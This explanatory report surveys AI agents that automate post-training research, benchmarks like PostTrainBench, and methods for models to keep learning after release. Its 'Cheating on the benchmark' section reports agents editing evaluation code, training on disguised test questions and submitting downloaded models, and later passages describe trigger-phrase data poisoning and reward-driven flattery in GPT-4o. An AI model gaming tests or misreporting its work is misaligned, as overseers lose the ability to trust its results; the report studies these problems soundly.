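*MetaCurate* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) filters fine-tuning data, where a real test takes fewer resources. It selects recordings of coding agents at work for another model to imitate. Developers usually keep the recordings in which the final code passes its tests. But an agent can reach a correct fix after a lot of pointless searching, and a failed attempt can contain a sound diagnosis. In pairs with one successful and one failed attempt, the language model acting as judge preferred the failed one 28.3% of the time.

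The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a verdict counts only if it names the same winner twice. The search then looks for the filter whose scores agree with the most verdicts:

C = (pairs in the judge's order + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

If a filter orders 86 of 100 pairs the same way as the judge and ties on 8, C is 0.90. An agent reads the pairs that the filter got wrong, along with the judge's reasons, and edits the filter's rules, its scoring guide and how it combines scores. In one search, C was 0.845 after three rounds and 0.912 at the end. The finished filter scores each recording separately, so it can process the whole collection without comparing recordings in pairs.

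Kim and colleagues trained a 9-billion-weight model on 1,000 recordings chosen by each selection method and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Selection | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Random | 61.7% | 52.9% |
| Hand-written rules | 63.1% | 54.4% |
| CurateEvo, which trains a model for each candidate filter | 62.7% | 53.6% |
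| MetaCurate | 64.0% | 56.5% |

On the first collection, the lead over hand-written rules is four or five problems out of 500. The margins of error come from testing each trained model three times, so they don't include the variation between training runs. The second collection gives better evidence, with a lead of about two points over the rules. MetaCurate also evaluated 45 candidate filters, while CurateEvo evaluated three and cost 3.5 times as much. The judge's preferences determine which data counts as good.

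### New architectures and learning rules

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar loop to data, network architectures and reinforcement learning. Its data results have the same figures as DataEvolve's and the two teams overlap, so these results are not independent confirmation. The architecture and reinforcement learning experiments are new.

In the first, the system redesigned attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. Standard attention needs disproportionately more computation as texts get longer, and researchers have proposed several designs that need less. Over 1,773 rounds, the system found 105 designs that beat one of these, DeltaNet, in tests on models with 340 million weights. The team trained five of them in models with 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.0% across the accuracy tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet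 and 51.4% for Mamba2, another human design.

Xu and colleagues gave the system about 150 notes from 100 research papers to start with. Of all the designs it tried, 51.7% came from those notes, 38.2% came from its own earlier results, and 10.1% were new. New designs made up only 6.6% of the 105 successful ones. The system mostly recombined and refined what people had published, as human researchers often do.

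The second experiment searched for a better version of GRPO, the method that compares a group of attempts at the same task. After 300 rounds, ten rules beat GRPO on a model with 4 billion weights, and three of them improved results in every subject tested on a model with 14 billion. The best score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 20.0% to 31.7%, a gain of three or four problems out of 30.

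One of the discovered rules compares each attempt with every other attempt instead of with the group's average. It calculates the advantage of attempt i as

A_i = the average of tanh(r_i − r_j) over all other attempts j

where r is the reward and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With two successes in eight attempts, a correct attempt gets +0.65 and a wrong one −0.22. Olmo 3's formula, which only subtracts the average, gives +0.75 and −0.25, in the same ratio of three to one. This isn't a coincidence. If every reward is 0 or 1, the two formulas always agree up to a constant factor for a given group size. With such rewards, any advantage over Olmo 3's version would have to come from the rule's other parts, which adjust the limits on each update and randomly ignore some of the most influential tokens.

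### Post-training a whole model

PostTrainBench gives an agent much more freedom. The agent receives a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 processor, but no data, code or suggested method. It has to submit a trained version of that model. Rank and colleagues paired each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 tasks. The table compares the best agent in their first results, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, with the developers' official post-trained versions of the same models.

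| Benchmark | Base models | Agent | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
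| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The average weights each benchmark by 1/(official score − base score), so a benchmark counts more if official post-training raised its score less. GPQA counts three times as much as BFCL.

Much of the agent's progress was in getting the model to answer in the right format. On GPQA, guessing would score 25%, but the base models scored 8.5% because many of their answers weren't in the required format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, the base models averaged 18.1%. The best agent, after ten hours of work, scored about five points higher than that.

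Agents sometimes beat the official models on a single benchmark. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's version scored 67%. The agent had a narrower goal, since it only had to do well on one test and Google wanted a general assistant, but it also had less computing time than official post-training, which takes thousands of processor-hours.

The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent. The time limit, the processor and the official models' score of 51.1% are unchanged from the first results, so the two sets of results are probably comparable. Scores had already risen quickly, from an average of 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 about six months later.

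Extra time did not always help. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. Many agents ended their runs early, some after two or three hours. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour. Scores also depended on the software used to run the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's own agent program and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

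### Cheating on the benchmark

Agents were not allowed to train on the test questions, edit the evaluation code or submit a different model. In early trials, one agent changed the evaluation code to inflate its score, and another downloaded a finished model. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions and had a language model review every run. A run that broke the rules got the untrained model's score.

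In a later batch of agents, the reviewer still flagged 23 cases. Opus 4.6, the best performer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it copied HumanEval problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copies harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5 loaded the complete GPQA test and repeated it ten times, with a code comment giving overfitting as the purpose. Kimi K2.5 submitted a finished model after its own training attempts had produced garbage, and disclosed this in the script.

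Some violations look more like forgetting than deceit. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had permission to use an OpenAI service for evaluation but not for producing training data. About two and a half hours into one run, it noted this restriction and switched to public datasets. At around hour seven, after several failed attempts, it used the service to generate data anyway. The rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could see. Agents also trained models on BFCL's test questions because the dataset's publisher had labelled them "train", a mistake a hurried engineer could also make.

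The reviewer can miss violations or flag innocent runs, so the counts are approximate. But an agent that works towards a benchmark score has the same incentive to cheat as a model in reinforcement learning, and far more ways to do it. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 21.6% with no runs flagged, which suggests that an agent can get a good result without cheating.

### Carrying out a plan and changing it

A final score doesn't reveal whether an agent chose a good approach or worked diligently on a poor one. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, separated the two by analysing 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. They define a strategy as a training algorithm, a source of data and a sequence of stages. Execution covers everything else, such as settings, data formats and bug fixes. For a run that never changes its strategy, the shortfall from the best possible score has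 two parts:

V* − V = (V* − V₁) + (V₁ − V)

V is the run's best score, V₁ is the best score its first strategy could have reached, and V* is the best score any strategy could have reached. Suppose V is 60, V₁ is 65 and V* is 80. Executing the first strategy perfectly would add 5 points, and the other 15 would require a new strategy.

The agents changed strategy in only 74 (2.1%) of 3,557 transitions from one training experiment to the next. Lim and colleagues call agents reliable at execution, but they also report that only 900 of the 1,338 runs launched any training.

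The first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code began with supervised fine-tuning of all the weights in 71.9% of cases. In 89.5% of cases, Codex began with a kind of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small number of weights and takes less compute. In AutoData, the choice of method also varied with the agent. Given the same web pages, GPT-5.5 used contests between documents in 91% of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.7 each used quotas for groups of documents in 87.5%.

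Kang and colleagues found the same narrow search in Curation-Bench. In one session of ten rounds, Claude Code tried two kinds of selection rule and spent the other eight rounds adjusting how many examples came from each source. Its best three scores were 33.63, 33.70 and 33.74. Scores from random selections typically differ by 0.3 points, so by the end the agent was probably reacting to noise.

To learn what would make an agent change its approach, Lim and colleagues ran further experiments with Claude Code and Opus 4.6 on one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. They first gave the agent a journal for recording results, a library of advice on training software, and a second agent that examined each trained model and suggested improvements.

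| Setting | GSM8K | HumanEval | Gap to the official model closed, three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.8 | 5.5 | 0% |
| Agent alone | 64.7 | 32.0 | 48.6% |
| Agent with the three aids | 77.3 | 62.8 | 75.1% |
| Official model | 88.7 | 66.5 | 100% |

The aids greatly improved execution. The agent adopted all 22 suggestions on details such as settings and output formats, but none of the 21 that called for a different strategy. On HumanEval, the second agent repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning, and the journal recorded that supervised fine-tuning had stopped helping. The main agent wrote a reinforcement learning script but never ran it, and instead produced 14 variants of supervised fine-tuning in a row.

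More compute didn't change this either. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the tokens the agent used. On AIME 2025, about 14 million additional tokens led to one more solved problem, which could easily be chance.

Whether human advice worked depended on when it came. Before one AIME run, a reviewer told the agent to spend most of its budget on reinforcement learning. The agent carried out the new plan competently and dropped a preparatory stage that it found unnecessary. But it then followed that plan as rigidly as it had followed its own, and its score peaked early.

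In another experiment, the researchers went back to the middle of a finished run and told the agent to switch to a strategy they named. The new branch beat the original continuation on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points on GSM8K. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it confirmed its existing strategy every time.

The 17.44 points come from one run, and the researchers chose both the moment and the alternative after they knew that run's outcome. The result shows that a better route existed, but an engineer watching live might not have found it. The 2.1% is also hard to judge without a comparable figure for people. With ten hours and one processor, a person might also hesitate to start again with a method that needs more computation. Human teams have default strategies too, and many begin post-training with example answers.

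Kang and colleagues tried to solve the problem with standing instructions. Giving the agent a list of possible strategies, or summaries of research papers, did not raise its best score. Requiring a written hypothesis with evidence before each change lowered the average from 33.7 to 32.9. The agent did better under a rule that it had to choose a published method in every round, adapt it and put it into code. The share of rounds that tried a new kind of selection rose from 27% to 67%, and the best session reached 34.9, beating two published methods that had used ten times as many examples and scored 34.1 and 34.5.

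The winning rule selected examples on which the model made large errors, because the model had the most to learn from them, and then removed those with the largest errors, which were likely to be noise. The method is still unpredictable. Results from its sessions ranged from 32.6 to 34.9 and averaged 34.0, only slightly better than the agent without instructions.

So both teams' agents changed strategy only when people demanded a specific kind of change. Lim and colleagues suggest training agents to decide for themselves whether to change strategy. A developer could copy a run at its midpoint, let one copy continue and make the other switch, and reward the choice that led to the higher score. This would give the agent practice at a decision that current training may rarely reward.

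### From ten hours to a laboratory

These benchmarks use models with at most 7 billion weights, a single target and short deadlines, whereas a laboratory has to balance many abilities in one model. They therefore don't test how an agent handles trade-offs like those in Olmo 3's midtraining mix. Lim and colleagues add that such benchmarks, including RSIBench-Data, which covers research on training data, often report only a final score. Two agents with equal scores could differ greatly in their ability to change a failing plan.

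The benchmarks may also understate what agents contribute in practice, because they exclude human help. An engineer who checks on an agent a few times a day can supply the instruction that the agents in these experiments lacked. The engineer would then make a few strategic decisions, and the agent would do most of the work between those decisions.

The agents in these studies are also quickly becoming outdated. Rank and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 evaluation of Sonnet 4.5, which found that it sped up particular tasks but did not automate the work of an entry-level researcher. That model scored less than half as much on PostTrainBench as Opus 4.6 did months later. Lim and colleagues used Opus 4.6 for their controlled experiments even though Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 were available. In preliminary runs, the newer models had either varied widely between runs or contaminated their training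 data, for example with test questions. The finding that agents stick to their first strategy therefore rests on older models and may not hold for newer ones.

Agents save engineers' time, but they don't make the experiments cheaper. Opus 4.5 cost $4.62 for its work on Gemma, while ten hours on the processor cost up to $30. For a model that takes weeks to train, the agent's fees would be negligible and each full test would cost millions of dollars. At that scale, an agent has to rely on small runs or on a judge, as engineers do, and can draw the wrong conclusion just as easily.

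## Why released models stay fixed, and attempts to let them keep learning

Laboratories normally stop changing a language model's weights when they release it. This is why Dupoux and colleagues claim that deployed models learn "essentially nothing". But a released model can still use new information while its weights stay fixed.

| Kind of change | Where the new information sits | What erases it |
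|---|---|---|
| Learning in context | The conversation or document the model is processing | Starting a new conversation |
| Stored notes | Files that the model writes and rereads | Deleting or overwriting the files |
| Retrieval | Documents that a search program looks through | Removing the documents |
| Weight update | The model | Later training |

Suppose a user tells an assistant that her company's financial year starts in April. The assistant can use this for the rest of the conversation, but not in a new one unless it saved a note or a search program finds the company's handbook. If the developer trained the model on the fact, the model wouldn't need the note or the handbook, but it might also start giving April as the start of other companies' financial years.

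### Whether this counts as learning

This is arguably learning, because performance improves with experience. ARC-AGI-3 tests players in unfamiliar environments whose rules they have to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model took fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a model can often improve an answer when it sees a user's criticism, but loses the improvement once the criticism is no longer in its context. Dupoux and colleagues call recent methods of adapting models during use "minor variations over an overall rigid system", and contrast them with children, who learn a whole language after birth.

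A fair test of whether a model keeps learning is whether its experience still helps after the original conversation ends. Learning in context by definition does not last that long, but stored notes could.

### Practising a board game

Epoch AI uses Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based board game, to test whether models improve with practice. The player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives in the opening segment. Models play this segment repeatedly and keep notes, and they are told that only the last playthroughs count. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reported that scores stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs.

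The models kept making the same tactical mistakes. Fatigue, the game's main form of damage, takes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost an average of 2.1 cards per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also tried few kinds of deck. A written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes were not the only obstacle. A more detailed guide later helped more.

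Epoch AI then began to measure learning directly, using a method described in its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. A model practises eight times and then plays two scored games. Its learning score is the better of those two scores minus the best score it gets when it has only two games in total. For example, a model that scores 12 with practice and 7 without it has a learning score of 5.

In July, learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that large gains over ten playthroughs first appeared with Fable 5.2 and two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. The comparison with humans is rough because Epoch AI calculates people's gains differently, in a way that may exaggerate them.

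So the best current models learn from practice with fixed weights, and "essentially nothing" no longer describes the system of model and notes. It still describes the model alone, which would start from scratch if someone deleted its notes. The quality of the notes also depends on the model's note-taking habits. An outside audit of the July version found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes.

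### When the weights have to change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating one open model, Qwen3-8B, as it goes through a series of stages. Some methods rewrite the prompt, and others change the weights. The paper measures forgetting by backward transfer:

B = the average of (R_last,k − R_k,k) over all stages k except the last

Here R_i,k is the accuracy on stage k after the model finishes stage i. If a model answers 70% of finance questions correctly after training on finance and 40% after then training on biology, finance contributes −30 points.

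No method did well at everything.

| What changed between stages | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: tool use, finance, biology | Self-distillation | Prompt rewriting forgot finance |
| Facts on Wikipedia, over four monthly snapshots | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation damaged unchanged facts |
| Company filings, 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation | Reinforcement learning and prompt rewriting did badly on later years |

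In self-distillation, the model learns from new data while an extra term pulls its predictions towards those it made before the update. This protected older skills when the subject changed, and it was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting values. But on the Wikipedia test, the model's score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The extra term doesn't distinguish outdated facts from current ones.

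A system that learns by rewriting its prompt can forget even though its weights never change. GEPA uses a language model to revise the prompt and keeps the revisions that score best. It raised accuracy in finance by almost 40 points, but nearly all of that gain was lost when it revised the same prompt for biology. On Wikipedia, it learned more new facts than any other method, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

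The results on company filings are harder to interpret. The task was to predict whether a share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after a filing. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on filings from years not yet used in training. Fewer of these years remained as training moved towards 2020. In a rising market, a model could also beat 50% by always predicting a rise.

The paper's most realistic test used chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook of advice from earlier attempts raised the success rate of a model with 32 billion weights from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains, so a developer who can't retrain a model could still gain a lot from a playbook. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts raised the success rate of a model with 8 billion weights from zero to 40.0%, but the fine-tuned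 model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains. *Learning on the Job* (2026) also studies agents with frozen weights that learn from feedback through a memory store.

### How a new task overwrites an old one

The oldest reason to freeze a model's weights is that learning a new task can make it forget an earlier one. Suppose a model learns café prices with two weights, one for a coffee and one for a cake. In task A, it learns that a coffee and a cake together cost €6. Both weights start at zero, and gradient steps raise each to 3. In task B, it learns that a coffee alone costs €2. Training lowers the coffee weight to 2 but leaves the cake weight at 3, because task B includes no cakes. The model now gets task B right but prices the pair at €5 instead of €6.

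Weights of 2 and 4 would fit both tasks, and training on both sets of examples together would produce them. The model had enough capacity for both, but the gradient for task B contained no information about task A. This is why developers mix earlier data into later training stages. To do the same after release, they would have to keep the old data and train on some of it again with every update.

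In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting with invented facts, such as a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on 20 facts, one after another, and then asked it about the first 19. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when training repeated each fact in the same two formats, and 46% when training used 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences.

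They then tested whether the varied examples protect a fact or make later training less destructive. The model learned one fact and then ten others, and the table shows how often it still correctly answered questions about the first.

| First fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How well the model retained a fact depended almost entirely on how it learned later ones. However carefully a developer teaches a fact, any later update can weaken the model's recall of it. Putting the fact in the prompt worked far better, with the original model answering 91% of questions, though under more lenient marking.

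### Other reasons to freeze the weights

Long training on changing tasks can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks that each involved telling two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as a model without hidden layers. Resetting a small share of little-used units throughout training prevented much of the decline.

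It can also be unclear what a model should learn from user data. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* notes that one reply from a user may call for several changes that apply in different situations, or may give no reliable basis for a lasting change. For example, "Shorter, please" could be a general preference or apply only to one email.

Users may also reward the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

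Some people would also feed a learning model bad data on purpose. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the larger ones trained on far more clean text. The experiments covered pretraining, but attackers could supply bad data more easily to a model that learned from conversations. Dupoux and colleagues note that people judge how much to trust a source before they learn from it, whereas in AI the engineers who select the data do this for the model.

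Keeping separate weights for each user would contain the damage but take a lot of storage. A model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 64 gigabytes, so a million personal copies would need 64 million gigabytes. Developers can reduce the storage needed by training a small add-on for each user and sharing the main weights.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is "loss of certification", not computing time. After release, a model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact file. The paper proposes restricting updates so that this file, which stores each weight in only 4 bits, stays the same while the running model learns. The reports would then still refer to the right file, but the running model's behaviour has to change if it learns anything,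 so earlier tests of that behaviour may no longer apply.

### Methods that update the weights after release

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it processes an input. One version, In-place TTT, makes small updates based on the text it is reading and discards them before the next input. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, it forgot little and accumulated nothing, as expected with temporary updates. Its accuracy on the company filings stayed between 34.5% and 51.5%. Although the method changes weights, it is closer to learning in context than to learning from experience built up over time.

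Other researchers have models write the training data for lasting updates. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage and writes training examples from it, such as a list of implications. A program fine-tunes the model on these examples and tests whether it can answer questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of examples that improve its answers.

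| Training data for the new passage | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's examples, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and examples from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's examples, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

The model had only 7 billion weights, but it learned to write training examples for itself that were slightly more useful than those from the much stronger GPT-4.1. The model therefore did part of its own data preparation. But researchers still supplied the passages and the questions that determined the reward, and performance on earlier passages fell as the model learned new ones. In SEAL's test, training on the plain passage added less than one point. The varied examples in the study by O'Neill and colleagues suggest why rewriting the passage helps.

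A third approach updates some of a model's weights more often than others. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) describes Hope, a design from Google researchers in which frequently updated blocks of weights absorb recent text and rarely updated blocks keep older knowledge. The design addresses the conflict between learning quickly and remembering, but the published tests used small models and did not follow one through months of use.

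Commercial products take a simpler route, in which developers retrain on live use and release new versions often. Cursor, which makes programming software, described its method in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types. In the company's example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if not, while showing nothing earns 0. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

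0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make no suggestion when p is below 25%. Releasing a version and collecting enough data for the next training step took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. The model keeps learning while in service, but engineers chose the reward, and a training system outside the model updates it. This works well partly because users judge each suggestion quickly and fairly clearly, which would not happen with medical or legal advice.

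Factories also have reasons to update models frequently. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations keep arriving while older ones stay in production, and the machines generate too much sensor data to store and retrain on. Continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. The study used real data but did not report on a system in use. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual learning feature that MVTec added to its commercial deep learning software to help it adapt to changing production conditions. Such tools have narrow tasks, so their owners can check after each update whether they still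 work on the old products.

### What fixed weights give overseers

If a model's weights don't change, testers can repeat an experiment on the same model and run new tests on it long after release. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published results on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original test. It also published the model's results on updated versions of its alignment tests. If Astra's weights had changed every day, neither set of new results would have described the model OpenAI released.

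Fixed training data also give overseers some control over what a model learns, because developers can remove hazardous material before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text that could help with biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. This was more than ten times as much training as models protected by earlier methods, applied after training, could resist. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

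Work by O'Neill and colleagues suggests why it may be safer never to teach a model something than to make it forget. They found 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact after later training. In the typical case, the statement of that fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. A tester who only asked questions would wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten the fact.

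However, O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, such as results from a search tool. Models will probably use such information more effectively as they get better at learning in context. Continual training on unfiltered conversations or web pages could also teach a model what the filter had kept out. A filter may remove biology that doctors and vaccine researchers need, so withholding information from dangerous users can make the model less useful to harmless ones.

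Because its weights are fixed, a released model's knowledge becomes outdated, and the model can repeat a mistake after thousands of users have corrected it. Dupoux and colleagues argue that larger training sets can't fully solve this, because real life always contains new cases and keeps changing. Developers can update facts with retrieval, but a model often needs more than a document to learn a new skill, as the smaller model did in the Gmail experiment.

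A model with fixed weights can still gain abilities through practice and note-taking. Epoch AI warned in July that if AI systems could learn on the job, dangerous capabilities would be harder to find before release, because a system could acquire them later. The board game results from autumn 2026 make this a practical concern, since testing a model with an empty notes folder can now underestimate what it does after practice. Testers could let a model practise before they measure it, and test it again as its notes grow. They can also read the notes, which are much easier to interpret than a change spread across billions of weights. OpenAI's safety documentation already looks beyond the weights to some extent, with a separate appendix for dots, always-on agents that the company launched in September, even though they run on GPT-6 Astra.

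Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that the more freedom their proposed system has to explore and learn, the harder it becomes to guarantee that it will keep to its intended objectives. They suggest that developers may need to audit its built-in controller, System M, and be able to intervene in it or constrain it. They also point out that evolution shaped animals to reproduce, but animals mostly follow stand-in signals, such as the urge to play or explore, which can lead to addiction or self-harm. An artificial learner with its own internal rewards could go wrong in a similar way, and after release its developers might not notice until its behaviour had changed.

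## The proposal to build data selection and control into the learner

Dupoux and colleagues want the learner to handle the data selection and control that engineers, programs and agents now handle outside it. In their design, System A learns from observation, System B learns from action, and System M controls both. They call it a blueprint, "a conceptual sketch requiring substantial future work". They have not built it, and the paper contains no experiments.

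### Observation, action and control

System A covers self-supervised learning from text, sound, images or video. It handles large amounts of data well and can discover abstract categories. But it has no mechanism to select what to observe next, and it is hard to tell causes from correlations by observation alone.

System B covers reinforcement learning and planning. It looks for the policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected value of

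r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

where r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. System B can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it usually needs a great many attempts, and someone has to specify the reward.

Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can reduce camera images to a few useful features and predict the results of actions, so that System B needs less trial and error. It can also reward B for reaching situations that A can't yet predict. System B can turn the camera or move an object to give A more informative data. Two game-playing programs, MuZero and Dreamer, already combine a learned model of the world with action, but engineers fixed in advance how the parts work together.

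System M is meant to make that arrangement flexible. Dupoux and colleagues compare it to the control plane of a computer network, which directs the traffic without carrying it. System M doesn't process raw images or motor commands. It receives a short list of signals s and chooses an action a according to a policy π(a | s). There are three kinds of signal:

- Signals about learning, such as prediction error, uncertainty and novelty.
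- Events that matter to the species, such as a face, a direct gaze or an object approaching fast.
- Signals from the body, such as pain, hunger or a low energy level.

System M opens and closes data paths between the sensors, Systems A and B, and a memory of past episodes. It can also switch a system between learning and running without learning, give it a target or a reward, and start a replay from memory. In animals, for example, pain interrupts the current plan and can cause lasting learning from a single event. The paper notes that an artificial system with pain-like signals would raise unresolved questions about its moral status.

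### Learning to open a jar

Imitation is the paper's main example of why a learner must alternate between watching and acting. Suppose a household robot sees a person open a jar with an unfamiliar lid. System M could direct the robot's learning as follows.

| Signal to System M | Action by System M | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A person in view, and high prediction error | Sends the camera images to A and switches it to learning | A learns to predict how the hands and the lid move |
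| Prediction error stops falling | Gives B the open jar as a goal | B tries to turn the lid |
| The robot's hand slips unexpectedly | Sends the attempt to A, B and memory | A corrects its model of the grip, and B tries a firmer one |
| Several failures without progress | Stops the attempts and points the camera at the person again | A learns that the person presses down before turning |
| The lid comes off, and the battery is low | Disconnects the motors and replays the attempts | B practises the successful sequence |

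The robot can't simply copy the person's movements, because its hand has a different shape. It has to reproduce the effect on the jar or work out which of its own movements correspond to the person's. Robotics engineers often avoid this problem through teleoperation, in which a person supplies the motor commands by steering the robot. Teleoperation limits how many skills a robot can acquire, and how quickly and nimbly it moves. With today's methods, an engineer would also choose the videos, decide when practice begins, and notice when the robot needs another demonstration.

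### Evolving the starting point

The three systems are hard to start because they depend on one another. System A needs the data that B's actions produce, B needs A's representation of the world, and M needs reliable signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues look to evolution for a solution, since animals inherit a highly structured nervous system rather than starting with random connections.

In their scheme, a set of numbers φ plays the role of a genome. It determines the first versions of A and B, and all of M:

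A_0, B_0, M = Init(φ)

During a simulated life, A and B change through contact with an environment, while M stays fixed:

A_(i+1), B_(i+1) = Update(M, A_i, B_i, environment)

At the end of the life, a fitness function L scores the whole sequence of A's and B's, and the outer loop looks for

the φ that minimises L(A_0, …, A_K; B_0, …, B_K)

A lower score is better here, despite the name "fitness". Because L covers the whole life, a learner that starts badly but improves quickly can score better than one that starts well. Suppose L adds up a robot's errors over five periods. A robot with errors of 6, 5, 5, 4 and 4 scores 24, while one with errors of 10, 4, 2, 2 and 2 scores 20. The outer loop selects the second robot's φ, although that robot was worse at birth.

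According to Dupoux and colleagues, people would make only the fitness function and the environments, and System M would provide the data filtering, the curriculum and the update rules. This seems to understate the human work, because people would also have to design the Init and Update procedures, choose the outer search method, and decide which signals M can receive and which paths it can switch. The paper also recommends an "evolutionary curriculum" of increasingly varied and unpredictable environments, which someone would have to plan. Even so, engineers would do all this before the learner's life began, and would no longer need to pick its examples or tell it when to practise.

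### What a million lives would cost

The outer loop gets only one score from each life, so Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of lives. Suppose each life takes 10²⁰ operations, enough to train a model with 100 million weights on about 167 billion tokens. A million lives would then take 10²⁶ operations. This would cost about $220 million at the price used in the earlier example of a training run, $2.2 million per 10²⁴ operations.

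A large laboratory could afford this, but the cost grows with the size of the learner. The 7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model took nearly 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, and a million lives that each required that much computation would cost about $2 trillion. Neither sum includes the cost of simulating the world in which the learner lives.

Time is also a problem. If each life lasts one simulated year, a thousand simulators running a thousand times faster than real time would take a year to simulate a million lives. The environments also have to be realistic, and the paper describes social partners and teachers as especially hard to simulate at scale. Meta-gradients need less computation, but they cover only a short part of a life.

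### What infants choose to look at

The case for System M depends partly on evidence that children select their own input. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven to eight months an animated box that opened again and again, sometimes revealing a toy and sometimes nothing. Each sequence continued until the infant looked away for a second. A statistical model estimated the probability p of each event from what the infant had already seen, and the researchers defined the event's complexity as

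−log₂ p

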